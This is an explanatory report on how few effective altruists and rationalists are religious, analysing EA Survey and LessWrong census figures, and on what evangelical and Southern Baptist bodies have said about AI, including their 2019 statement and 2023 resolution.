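# Religion among effective altruists and rationalists, and AI safety's ties to religious groups

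## Who are the effective altruists, the rationalists and the religious groups concerned with AI?

Effective altruism and the rationalist community are overlapping movements that grew up in the 2000s and 2010s, mostly online, at a few elite universities and around the San Francisco Bay Area technology industry. Many of the first people to warn about losing control of advanced artificial intelligence came from these movements, as did much of the funding for that work. Most of their members are atheist or agnostic. Religious bodies have raised their own concerns about AI, from evangelical statements to a May 2026 encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine or social teaching), but they have only limited ties to the two movements.

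### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways to do the most good. Scholars at Oxford first developed the idea, and the name dates from 2011. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. Anyone who uses its principles to look for better ways of helping counts as a participant, regardless of which cause they choose or how little they give.

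Effective altruism has four main principles. Some actions do hundreds of times more good than others, so people should weigh how much good each would do. A person's distance, nationality or date of birth shouldn't affect how much their welfare counts, and animals count too. Beliefs should change when the evidence does. Time and money are limited, so helping one cause means passing over another. A standard example is the insecticide-treated bednet. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that nets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries often spend more than $1 million to save one, roughly 180 times as much.

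Effective altruists came to AI by the same method that led them to bednets, which is to look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. AI looked large to them because the leading companies want to build systems that match or beat people at every task, which could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It looked neglected because, by the estimate in *Effective altruism in depth*, only a few thousand researchers work on keeping such systems in line with human values, while hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions work on making them more powerful. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, strengthens the case because a disaster with AI could affect every later generation. The case doesn't depend on longtermism, though, since somebody who expects powerful AI within a decade can worry just as much about people already alive.

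### The rationalist community

The rationalist community consists of people around the forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten who study how to reason better. It is unrelated to the philosophical school of rationalism associated with Descartes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a spin-off from an older group blog, and his long series of essays, the Sequences, gave the community much of its vocabulary. Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and followed it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. Rationalists want reasoning to give them true beliefs and help them reach their goals, so they often discuss cognitive biases and Bayesian inference, a rule for revising how strongly one believes something as evidence comes in.

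Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, nine years before LessWrong. The institute began by researching how to design a "friendly" AI. By 2023 or 2024 it had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and it turned to policy and public communication. *Welcome to LessWrong*, the site's page for newcomers, explains that many members want to improve the world as much as they can and concluded years ago that AI would matter enormously to humanity's future. It describes the team that runs the site as motivated mainly by making powerful AI turn out well.

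The effective altruist and rationalist communities overlap heavily, but many people belong to one and disown the other. Neither keeps a membership list, so knowledge of their beliefs comes from voluntary surveys, mainly the EA Survey for effective altruists and *The LessWrong Community Census* for rationalists. Scott Alexander started the census, and other volunteers have since continued it. Both surveys reach people who feel attached enough to their community to fill in a long questionnaire.

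### Existential risk, superintelligence and alignment

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that could never be ended would qualify even if everybody survived, but a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not, provided civilisation recovered.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The word refers only to ability, not to whether a machine is conscious or has a soul, which religious writers on AI often care about more.

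The worry that joins these two ideas starts with companies' attempts to build AI more capable than people. If the companies succeed, people will have to govern systems that can out-think them. If those systems act on aims that differ from ours, humanity may end up with about as much say over its future as chimpanzees have over theirs, a favourite comparison among effective altruists. AI alignment is the technical problem of making such systems further human values. "AI safety advocates" here means the people and organisations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, above all loss of human control. A rival group of researchers and activists, usually under the name "AI ethics", thinks this emphasis is misplaced and would rather concentrate on harms AI systems already cause.

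### How the two communities fed AI safety

Ideas about AI safety spread first through books and forums. *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, made the case for alignment research to a general audience and became a bestseller. Effective altruists then helped to found research centres, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and to start alignment teams inside DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly account of this growth, treats the overlapping groups as one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It traces how the community sustained itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus club, find the forums, choose a career on their advice and end up building language models at a technology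 company. Students would have been unlikely to come across these ideas in a church.

Much of the money came from one funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its founders include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. These figures are the funder's own and exclude its separate spending on biosecurity, but they show how much the field still depends on a funder close to effective altruism.

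Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists understand and justify their giving. Their three case studies were AI safety, neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat. Churches rest their authority mainly on scripture, doctrine and tradition, so they and effective altruists start from different ideas of who is entitled to be heard on subjects like AI safety.

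AI safety now extends beyond the effective altruists and rationalists. In May 2023 hundreds of AI professors and the heads of major AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes the same year. A rough count in 2025, which included public bodies in London, Brussels and Beijing, found about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. The true figure is probably higher, because the count missed people who do this work but don't call it AI safety.

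Some of the founders' generation have also dropped the label. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay that circulated on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. This is one insider's impression and isn't based on a count.

Surveys of effective altruists and rationalists cover one source of the AI safety field, not the whole field. They are probably still a fair guide to the religious views of the people who built it, since people don't change religion when they stop identifying with either group. They provide very little information about others who work on AI safety, such as civil servants in Brussels or computer scientists in Beijing.

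### The religious bodies

A religious constituency is a body of believers with leaders and institutions that can speak for it in public life. The constituencies that matter most here are Christian, and they differ widely in who has the right to speak for them and whether believers must heed what is said.

The Catholic Church is the most centralised of the religious groups. The Holy See, its central government under the pope, can take a single position on behalf of a church of about 1.4 billion people. It also has diplomatic relations with most states, which no Protestant body has. When a pope publishes an encyclical, bishops and Catholic universities everywhere have to take it into account. In the United States, the national conference of bishops promotes Catholic teaching in politics through letters to Congress and a staff in Washington. Lay Catholics make their own voting decisions and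 are split between the parties.

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has more than 12 million members in some 46,000 churches and works in nearly the opposite way. Each congregation governs itself, chooses its own pastor and owns its own building. Once a year the churches send delegates, called messengers, to a national meeting that votes on resolutions. A resolution records the views of that year's messengers and does not bind any church. The convention's public policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, presents Southern Baptist views to lawmakers.

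Southern Baptists are evangelicals, meaning Protestants who stress conversion, the authority of the Bible and active witness to their faith. In American politics, "evangelical" also refers to a voting bloc, and the two groups don't fully overlap. The National Association of Evangelicals, founded in 1942, includes about 40 denominations as well as individual churches, colleges and charities. It can issue statements and lobby on its members' behalf, but it has no power over them, and the Southern Baptist Convention isn't a member. An evangelical position on AI is therefore always that of a particular group of evangelicals.

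The mainline Protestant churches are the older, generally more liberal denominations, such as the United Methodist Church, the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, the Presbyterian Church (USA) and the Episcopal Church. The Methodists, the largest of them, have roughly four million members in the United States. Each denomination has a national assembly that adopts official positions on social questions, so its statements have a more formal standing than a Baptist resolution, though ordinary members often hold other views.

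### Their numbers and their political weight

The best recent figures for the United States come from PRRI, a polling organisation that studies religion in public life. Its 2025 Census of American Religion draws on a random sample of 40,000 adults, with a national margin of error below one percentage point. Of US adults, 66% are Christian, 6% belong to other religions, and 28% are religiously unaffiliated.

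| Group | Share of US adults | Republican | Conservative | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White evangelical Protestants | 13% | 66% | 71% | 55 |
| White mainline and other non-evangelical Protestants | 13% | 47% | 44% | 55 |
| White Catholics | 12% | 45% | 49% | 59 |
| Hispanic Catholics | 8% | 20% | 29% | 46 |
| Black Protestants | 7% | 7% | 23% | 49 |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 28% | 14% | 18% | 41 |

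PRRI sorts Christians by race as well as by belief, so the 13% leaves out Black and Hispanic evangelicals, and Catholics of all races come to about 22% of adults. Its "religiously unaffiliated" category covers atheists, agnostics and people who answer "nothing in particular", many of whom still believe in God or a higher power. The EA Survey instead groups atheist, agnostic and non-religious respondents under a single answer, "non-religious", so comparing figures from the two surveys takes some caution.

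These groups matter politically because they are split unevenly between the parties. White Christians make up 68% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats. White evangelicals are 28% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats, while the unaffiliated are 13% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. A Republican legislator therefore answers to voters who are mostly white Christians, and evangelicals can decide a primary election, where only the party's own supporters tend to vote. Advocates who want an AI law to pass with conservative votes have reason to care what pastors think of it. Democratic legislators also have religious voters to consider, though different ones, since 34% of Democrats are Christians of colour.

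Affiliation figures overstate how many people a religious leader can reach. PRRI found that 26% of Americans attend services at least weekly, down from 31% in 2013, and that 53% seldom or never go. White evangelicals' share of the adult population fell from 17% to 13% over the same period. Even so, churches have people nearly everywhere, which AI safety organisations do not. Southern Baptists alone average more than a hundred congregations for each of the 435 districts of the House of Representatives, though these cluster in the South, where Republicans are strong.

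## How many effective altruists and rationalists are religious, and why so few?

About four in five respondents to the effective altruism movement's survey are atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Among LessWrong readers the share is about nine in ten, although most of them grew up in families that believed in God. Both communities recruit largely through universities, the computing world and blogs, and early rationalist writing treated religion as a failure of reasoning. Groups with few believers also tend to attract few new ones. It is hard to say how much each factor matters, because the surveys record members' beliefs and don't cover people who stayed away.

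### Effective altruists

Six waves of the EA Survey have included a question about religion. Katie Gertsch's report on the 2017 survey gives the figures for the first three. Those for the last three come from Lauren Whetstone's *EA Survey 2018 Series*, the 2019 report by Rethink Charity (the non-profit that then ran the survey), and Willem Sleegers and David Moss's *EA Survey 2022*.

| Survey | Sample | Atheist, agnostic or non-religious |
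|---|---|---|
| 2014 | at least 863 | 87% |
| 2015 | 2,352 | 87% |
| 2017 | 1,837 | 80.6% |
| 2018 | 2,607 | 80% |
| 2019 | 2,513 | about 86% |
| 2022 | 3,567 | 79.8% |

(The 2014 sample is the number of people who gave their gender, so the true total may be a little higher.)

In the table, the percentage of effective altruists who are religious rises, falls, and rises again over eight years. Differences in the denominators used are a more likely explanation than real changes in how religious the movement was.

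The 2018 survey is the easiest one to check because Whetstone published the raw counts. On the religion question, 1,883 people chose "atheist, agnostic, or non-religious", 209 chose Christian, 88 other, 79 Buddhist, 41 Jewish, 7 Muslim and 4 Hindu, and 54 preferred not to answer. That makes 2,365 people, although the sample was 2,607, so some 240 skipped the question altogether. The non-religious share then depends on who goes into the total:

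| Who counts in the 2018 total | People | Non-religious share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sample | 2,607 | 72% |
| Everyone who ticked any answer | 2,365 | 80% |
| Leaving out "prefer not to answer" | 2,311 | 81% |
| Leaving out "other" as well | 2,223 | 85% |

The published 80% is a share of everyone who chose an answer. Excluding people who chose "other" or "prefer not to answer", which is reasonable, would raise the figure to 85%.

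Rethink Charity's 2019 percentages probably exclude people who answered "other" or preferred not to answer. The report gave about 86% as non-religious and 5.4% as Buddhist, which leaves less than 9% for everybody else. In 2018, Christians, Jews, Muslims, Hindus and those two groups together made up 17%, and it is hard to believe that this share halved in a year. Without the two groups, the 2018 figure is about 12%, which is much closer to the 2019 figure. The 2019 report doesn't state its denominator, so this is an inference, but it accounts for most of the change.

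Some charts in the 2022 report first showed percentages of all respondents, while others showed percentages of those who answered the question, and readers wrote in to ask whether 69.58% or 79.81% of effective altruists were non-religious. Both were correct, since the first is a percentage of all 3,567 people who took the survey and the second is a percentage of the roughly 3,100 who answered the religion question. Sleegers and Moss redrew the charts to show only percentages of those who answered. They also saw no sign that people were avoiding the religion question in particular, since about as many answered it as answered other questions at a similar point in the survey.

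Their report concludes that the religious make-up of the sample "has not changed significantly since 2019". But the headline non-religious share fell from 86% in 2019 to 79.8% in 2022, a gap far too big to be chance in samples this large. Presumably they recalculated the 2019 figure on the 2022 basis before comparing the two. The apparent rise in religiosity most likely reflects a change in how the figure was calculated. The 2018 and 2022 figures look like the safest pair to compare, and they differ by less than a percentage point.

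The non-religious share fell from 87% in 2015 to 80.6% in 2017. Gertsch suggested that this could mean people of faith were finding more of a place in the movement. Sleegers and Moss call 2017 a "strange outlier year", but they were discussing the survey's data on race, and the 2018 survey produced the same religious split, so the lower figure wasn't a one-off. However, Gertsch's report doesn't give the denominators for 2014 and 2015, so it's unclear whether the drop reflects a real change.

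The first version of Gertsch's report described the inclusion of religious people as possibly "improving". A reader commenting on the report asked her to write "increasing" instead, arguing that not everyone in effective altruism thinks having more religious members is a good thing. The survey team agreed to the change.

The 2024 survey, with 2,078 respondents, did not ask about religion. The team rotates questions on religion, politics and diet to keep the questionnaire short. No later survey appears to have come out, so the 2022 figure is the most recent for the movement.

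### Rationalists

The LessWrong census has more detailed answer options than the EA Survey. It separates atheists from agnostics and lukewarm believers from committed ones, and also asks about the family a person grew up in. The 2023 census received 558 responses. In the table below, a theist believes in a personal God, a deist believes in a creator who leaves the world alone, and a pantheist identifies God with the universe.

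| Religious view | Respondents in 2023 | Their families when they were growing up |
|---|---|---|
| Atheist and not spiritual | 67.1% | 17.4% |
| Atheist but spiritual | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Agnostic | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Deist, pantheist or similar | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Lukewarm theist | 2.4% | 35.8% |
| Committed theist | 3.7% | 24.5% |
| Mixed or other | not offered | 6.5% |

In 2023, atheists and agnostics together made up 91% of respondents, and theists 6%. *2022 Survey Results*, with only 186 respondents, put atheists who were not spiritual at 70.5%, compared with 67.1% in 2023. Samples of this size can't distinguish the two figures, so they don't show a trend.

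In the table, 325 of the 539 people who described their families (60%) came from theist homes, but only 33 respondents were theists themselves. Even if all 33 came from theist homes, 292 of the 325 people raised in them (90%) were not theists. If some of the 33 came from other homes, the proportion is higher.

Some of these 292 people may never have believed much, even as children. The question was about their family's religion, not their own childhood belief, and the largest group of theist families was lukewarm. The census also had no question about when people stopped believing, so it can't distinguish those who left religion before finding LessWrong from those who left after reading Yudkowsky.

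The census also asked people to assign probabilities to various claims. Half of the 474 who answered gave the existence of God a probability of 1% or less. The average was 10.6% because a small number of believers gave very high answers. For the claim that some religion is correct, the median answer was one in a hundred million. The typical respondent was confident that religion is false, whereas pollsters find that many unaffiliated people are vaguely indifferent to it.

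The community has secular versions of some of the things a church provides. About 18% of the 2023 respondents had attended a Secular Solstice, a winter ceremony that rationalists hold. When the census asked people to name the most important community in their lives, 33 wrote in something to do with rationality, 16 wrote in something to do with effective altruism, and five wrote in their church.

### Who the surveys reach

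There are no membership lists to sample from, so nobody can check whether the people who respond to these surveys resemble those who don't. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, which also produced the 2022 and 2024 reports, tried to get around this in *Demographics*, its technical analysis of the 2020 survey. It compared respondents by where they had found the survey link. About 23% came through the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, 20% through the EA Forum and 15% through local groups.

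Respondents to the 2020 survey were young whichever way they reached it, but some other results depended heavily on the route. Men made up 84% of those who arrived from LessWrong or a related forum, 63% of those from local groups, and 59% of those who had received a link from somebody else. The survey didn't ask about religion, so nobody can run the same check on belief. But since the share of men varied by 25 points, the share of Christians might vary too. A Methodist who gives to bednet charities because of something she heard at church, and who has never looked at the EA Forum, is unlikely to see the survey.

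A religious person who answers the effective altruism survey might still not be counted. In 2018 the analysts received 3,537 responses and kept the 2,607 from people who called themselves effective altruists. In 2019 they kept 2,513 of 2,987, this time asking whether people subscribed to the movement's basic ideas and could loosely be described as effective altruists. A believer who does everything the movement recommends but thinks of it as Christian charity could fall outside both definitions.

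Comparing effective altruists and rationalists with the American public makes them look more unusual than they are, because many of them live in less religious countries. PRRI counts 28% of American adults as unaffiliated, compared with the 80% figure for effective altruists, but only 39% of the effective altruists surveyed in 2019 lived in the United States. Another 16% lived in Britain, 7% in Germany and 7% in Australia, all of which are less religious than the United States. Only half of the LessWrong respondents in 2023 were American.

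But many of those unaffiliated Americans are believers of some kind, so the gap in actual belief is wider than the gap between 28% and 80%.

The same two problems affect any attempt to compare readers of Astral Codex Ten with the public. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, by the organiser of the LessWrong census, attempts this using the blog's 2025 survey and the 2024 round of a long-running American survey that interviews a random sample of adults. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents, more than ten times as many as the 2023 LessWrong census, but a larger sample doesn't correct for self-selection.

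There is no known figure for how many people working on AI safety are religious. A survey would be practical. Berg (2024), in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports that the technology company AE Studio separately surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists in spring 2024 and collected about 375 responses in total. Until somebody publishes a figure, any estimate for AI safety staff is a guess based on the communities that many of them came from.

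That guess could also be wrong because religious members may differ from others in how engaged they are with the movement. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, which draws on survey waves up to 2024, finds that engagement is by far the strongest predictor of which causes members prioritize. Highly engaged members rate AI risk higher, while less engaged ones put more weight on global poverty and climate change. Religious members could easily be less engaged than average, if they feel out of place or already have a community. AI safety would then be even more secular than effective altruism as a whole. They could also be more engaged, having joined despite feeling out of place. The reports don't break religion down by engagement, so either is possible.

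### Recruitment

The most obvious explanation for the shortage of believers is that both communities found their members in places where few people are religious. In the 2022 survey, half of respondents had first become involved in effective altruism by the age of 24, and 41% of those who had joined within the past year were students. About 12% had attended one of the world's ten highest-ranked universities. Computer science and mathematics were the most common subjects of study in 2019.

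LessWrong drew on an even narrower group. In 2023, 57% of survey respondents worked or studied in computing. The largest share, 28.5%, found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. Another 16% came through links from Scott Alexander's blogs and 11% through friends. A community that recruits young programmers through fan fiction and blogs is unlikely to have the same religious makeup as a typical American town.

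Recruitment may not explain the whole gap. If it did, about 80% of the people who came across effective altruism would have to be non-religious already. Young Americans are less religious than their elders, but well under 80% of them are unaffiliated. Moss did a similar analysis of the movement's political leanings, in a discussion under the 2022 report, and found that youth and education could explain only part of the skew. Elite computer science departments may well be far more secular than young people in general, but the religious students in them still seem to join effective altruism less often than their classmates.

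A secular upbringing does not by itself explain why so few LessWrong users are religious. Only about a third of the 2023 survey respondents came from atheist or agnostic homes, and only 8% said that their family had not been religious in living memory. The community also attracts people who have already left their parents' religion, or leads them to leave it.

### Early rationalist writing

The founding texts of LessWrong were openly hostile to religion, and Yudkowsky repeatedly used it as his example of how thinking goes wrong. In one early essay in the Sequences, he called it a modern excuse to say that religion deals with matters science can't test. He cited the Hebrew Bible, in which the prophet Elijah challenges the priests of Baal to a public contest to see whose god will set fire to an altar. Yudkowsky pointed out that this is an experiment, with a clear prediction and a control group.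 He argued that believers started calling their claims untestable only after the tests had begun to come out badly.

Another essay discussed "belief in belief", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for thinking it is good to believe something and mistaking that for believing it. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from Carl Sagan, in which a man claims to have a dragon in his garage. When visitors can't see it, he says it's invisible, and when they propose listening for its breathing, he says it's silent. He always knows in advance which test will fail, so some part of him must know that there is no dragon.

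A third essay, from 2009, is more relevant to recruitment. Yudkowsky argued that religion was a symptom of a wider problem, and that arguing against it directly would do little good if people kept reasoning badly about everything else. He wanted to teach, without ever mentioning religion, general thinking skills that would leave people unable to keep believing in it. A religious reader who understood this would know that the community's founder regarded the loss of her faith as a sign that its teaching had worked.

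In the 2023 census, 38% of respondents said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and about 60% said they had read at least half. LessWrong's entry on religion lists belief in belief as part of religion. A reader objected that this was dismissive and that the arguments collected there were really arguments against dogmatism.

The essays probably attracted more people who were already atheists than they converted to atheism, given where the readers came from, though the census can't settle this. It is also quite possible that the essays had their largest effect on people who never show up in the data because they read a few pages, took offence and left.

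Effective altruism has no canon of essays against religion like LessWrong's, yet about 80% of its members are non-religious, so such essays can't be necessary for a secular movement. LessWrong's figure is about ten points higher, but the essays can't account for the whole difference, because the two surveys ask different questions and LessWrong leans more heavily towards computing. The essays seem to have had a modest effect on a community that would have been mostly secular anyway.

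### Consequentialist ethics

In the 2019 EA Survey, 80.7% of respondents identified with consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. In most religious ethics, results matter, but some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. The Catholic Church, for example, teaches that deliberately killing an innocent person can never be justified, even to save many others. A believer who learns about effective altruism through arguments about maximising welfare might reasonably conclude that it is based on a moral theory she rejects.

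This explanation has some merit, but it has two problems. The first is that the movement could easily have so many consequentialists because it has so many atheists, rather than the reverse. People who give up religion also give up its list of forbidden acts, and consequentialism is an obvious view to adopt next.

The other problem with the idea that consequentialism keeps believers out is that effective altruists are both more consequentialist and more religious than LessWrong users. About 64% of LessWrong respondents in 2023 accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, compared with 81% of effective altruists in 2019. The surveys offered different answer options and took place four years apart, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it suggests that moral theory is not the main reason so few are religious.

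The movement's principles also don't require anyone to be a consequentialist. A Christian who thinks she has a duty to the poor has an obvious reason to want her donations to do more good. Gertsch reports that the 2017 survey asked whether people saw effective altruism as an opportunity, an obligation or a "moral duty". The last option was new that year, and about as many people chose it as had chosen "both" opportunity and obligation in 2015. Many religious people would be comfortable describing effective altruism as a moral duty.

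### Few believers attract few believers

A reader of the 2022 report gave the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions, which is that most people like to be in places where a fair number of the others resemble them. A newcomer who finds nobody like her may decide that the place isn't meant for her, even if everybody is friendly. Lopsided numbers can therefore persist long after the original cause has disappeared.

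In the 2018 survey, about 9% of those who answered the religion question were Christians. If people turned up to meetings at random, a Christian at a meeting with twenty other people would meet about two fellow Christians on average, and about one time in six she would meet none. It would be much lonelier for a Muslim. Of the 2,365 people, 7 were Muslim, so he would have to meet more than 300 effective altruists before he could expect to find another.

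These numbers are also accurate only if people report their beliefs truthfully. The same reader wondered whether right-leaning members express their views as often as left-leaning members do, and wondered the same about religion. If religious members keep quiet, newcomers will notice fewer of them than the survey counts.

Researchers could probably measure how strong this effect is. To study it among political conservatives, Moss suggested giving people descriptions of an effective altruism conference, varying which attendees are described, and seeing whether interest in the movement rises or falls. The same design would work for religion. One version could mention a pastor and a Catholic student, while the other left them out. If religious readers were more interested when these attendees were included, the movement's composition would matter by itself. If they weren't, the movement's ideas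 or the way it presents them would more likely explain why so few members are religious.

The survey data could also show whether believers never join or join and then leave. Sleegers and Moss used a method for gender and race that would also work for religion, though their report doesn't apply it there. They took everyone who had joined in a given year and compared that cohort's makeup across successive surveys. If women were dropping out faster than men, the cohort should have become more male over time, and they found no significant evidence that it did. A cohort that grew more secular would point to religious members leaving or losing their faith.

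On the available evidence, recruitment probably explains most of why there were so few religious people at the start, and the makeup of the membership has probably helped keep the number low. Effective altruism recruited from a wider range of ages in 2022 than in 2014, and later cohorts included more women and somewhat fewer white people. The religious split, as far as anyone can tell, hardly changed between 2018 and 2022. That is roughly what one would expect if the existing mix perpetuated itself, but it would also be true if effective altruism appealed less to believers than to other people.

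### Religious effective altruists

In the 2018 survey, 428 respondents chose a religion or "other", which is 18% of those who answered the question, excluding people who preferred not to say. Nearly half of the 428 were Christians. If the survey sample is representative, about 900 of every 10,000 effective altruists are Christian. The movement claims tens of thousands of participants, so that would mean a few thousand Christians worldwide.

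Buddhists are the group that grew, from 1.9% of respondents in 2017 to 3.3% in 2018 and 5.4% in 2019. Rethink Charity thought this might be because more Asian people took the survey. That can partly explain the growth, since the Asian share of Buddhist respondents rose from 12% in 2018 to 19% in 2019. But non-Asian Buddhists also grew over that year, from about 2.9% of all respondents to 4.4%. Most Buddhist effective altruists are therefore not Asian. Many of them may have come to Buddhism as adults through meditation, which requires less supernatural belief than most churches do.

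On LessWrong, the gap between religious identity and religious belief is even clearer. In the 2023 census, 87 people named a religion that they practised: 24 Christians, 16 Jews, 14 Buddhists, 3 Muslims, 2 Hindus and 28 others. Another 33 explained that they weren't religious and had clicked on the question by accident. Only 48 respondents described themselves as theists, deists or pantheists, so at least 39 people practised a religion without identifying as believers in any sort of God. For anyone hoping to connect rationalists with churches, the 24 Christians are probably a better guide than the 87.

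Believers have formed their own groups within the movement, including Effective Altruism for Christians, EA for Jews, Muslims for Effective Altruism and Buddhists in Effective Altruism. These groups give religious members a place where their faith isn't unusual, as it is in the wider movement. They can also argue for effective giving in terms that a congregation would recognise.

Effective altruists disagree about how far that can go. One reader of the 2022 report thought it would be extremely good if Christian conservatives gave more effectively, but thought it would never happen under the name of effective altruism. It would need separate institutions, probably built by people who put community first and don't share the movement's universalist outlook. Another reader was more relaxed. He pointed to World Vision, a large charity popular with American evangelicals, and imagined a bednet charity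 that printed Bible verses in its leaflets and sewed them into the nets, which he said would be no less effective for it.

Bednets are an easier case than AI because a church that wants to help the poor already knows that malaria exists. Work on AI also has far fewer religious insiders. If Christians made up the same share of the roughly 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations as of respondents to the 2018 EA Survey, there would be about 100 of them worldwide, spread over research labs, think tanks and government offices in several countries.

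## What have evangelical leaders and Protestant churches said about AI?

American evangelical leaders have taken public positions on AI since 2019. They often appeal to the doctrine that God made humans in his image and so gave them a dignity no machine can share. Their early texts contain almost nothing about losing control of advanced AI. That concern became prominent in May 2025, in a letter to President Trump. The signers also insisted that America must win the AI race. The mainline denominations have held meetings on AI, and their national council hopes to develop joint guidance in 2027. Some pastors connect AI with the end of the world, and many more use it to prepare for Sunday services.

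### The 2019 statement of principles

The Southern Baptists' public policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019) in Washington on 11 April 2019. Christianity Today (2019), whose editor in chief signed it, reported about 65 initial signatories, and the total later passed 70. Signatories included the pastor Matt Chandler, the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw, and J. D. Greear, then president of the Southern Baptist Convention. They signed as individuals, and no denomination voted on the text.

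Each of the statement's 12 articles says what the signers affirm and what they deny. They affirm that God gave every person equal worth and the capacity for moral choice, and deny that technology should ever receive the same standing. They welcome AI as an aid to human reasoning, but say people can't hand their moral responsibility over to it, because God will judge people, not their tools, for what the tools do. Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* (2019) commended the signers for doubting that computers could become conscious moral agents.

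The signers believe that people matter because of what God made them, so a machine that reasons better than people would not make them matter less, as it might if their worth depended on reasoning. They could therefore predict calmly that AI would far surpass many human abilities. Their argument concerns the status of humans, though, and a machine with no moral status could still be dangerous.

In the article on work, the signers describe labour as part of God's plan for people. They deny that a person's worth comes down to economic contribution, and they want churches to help those who lose their jobs. They also reject using AI to move towards lives of pure leisure, even if society could afford it, though many technologists would see such lives as the whole point of automation.

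The signers want government to protect against harm and respect civil liberties. They think the public should help shape AI policy rather than leave it to developers or governments alone, that humans should review any lethal use of AI in war, and that no government should hand its authority to a machine. They do not name any bill, agency or safety test.

They also don't discuss humans losing control of AI. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* highlighted a line from the preamble telling Christians not to fear the future. The signers' confidence rests on their trust that nothing people build can defeat God's plan, not on a technical judgement that AI will be safe. Christians with the same trust have lived through plagues and world wars, and the doctrine doesn't rule out a similar disaster caused by AI.

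An evangelical AI scientist called the ERLC's text disappointing in the Wall Street Journal's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019), but agreed that scientists shouldn't be the only people with a say. Other evangelicals told the ERLC that the text was too narrow theologically. The ERLC replied that the narrowness was deliberate, since it had never claimed to speak for all evangelicals.

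### The Southern Baptist resolution of 2023 and what followed

The Southern Baptist Convention voted to adopt *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* at its annual meeting in New Orleans on 14 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. A spokesperson for the convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission claimed, in a report by The Baptist Paper (2023), that this was the first definitive statement on AI ethics passed by a national denomination.

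The messengers shared the 2019 signers' view of human nature and argued for it more directly. They rejected the assumption that being human is a matter of having certain abilities. They held that God grants humans their status, so human worth doesn't depend on "what we do or contribute to society". They also predicted in the resolution that new technologies would surpass human ability "in particular ways".

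The resolution has no separate passage on jobs, but its messengers objected to companies that deploy technology merely for profit, efficiency and productivity at the expense of people's dignity. By their reasoning, a truck driver who loses his job to a machine has the same worth as before. That doesn't settle whether anyone should slow automation or compensate him.

Southern Baptists called on "civic, industry, and government leaders" to develop, maintain, regulate and use AI with the utmost care. Alford (2023), in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence*, reported that their resolution would guide the denomination's lobbyists as well as its church leaders. The lobbyists could cite it in support of almost any AI bill that claims to protect human dignity, and it would rarely oblige them to oppose one.

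The resolution doesn't mention superintelligence or loss of control. The messengers came closest in the last clause, where they confessed that God will end the world in his own time and that no technology can usurp his power. It's unclear whether they meant to rule out human extinction from AI, though the clause could be read that way. Someone can believe that God decides when history ends and still expect people to do great damage first, and the same messengers warned of "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" if people used AI unwisely.

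The ERLC later based a handbook for churches, *The Work of Our Hands*, on the 2019 and 2023 texts. The handbook uses the word "control" to refer to God, who it says has sovereign control over everything, "including even the most advanced AI systems". Its practical advice covers everyday cases, such as a pastor who lightly edits sermons drafted by AI, a seminary student who reads summaries instead of books, and teenagers who have never written a school paper without a chatbot. *The Work of Our Hands* advises pastors to study the biblical text and pray over it before they turn to AI, and calls it "unwise and unethical" to let the software do that work. Preparing a sermon is supposed to change the preacher, which can't happen if he skips the preparation.

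Southern Baptists do not seem to have passed another national resolution on AI since 2023. *SBC Resolutions Committee wades into hot topics* (Wingfield, 2026) described six of the 11 resolutions proposed for the June 2026 meeting, and none of the six was about AI. That month, Baptist Press (2026) reviewed the convention's work on AI and mentioned nothing between the 2023 resolution and a new document for ministers.

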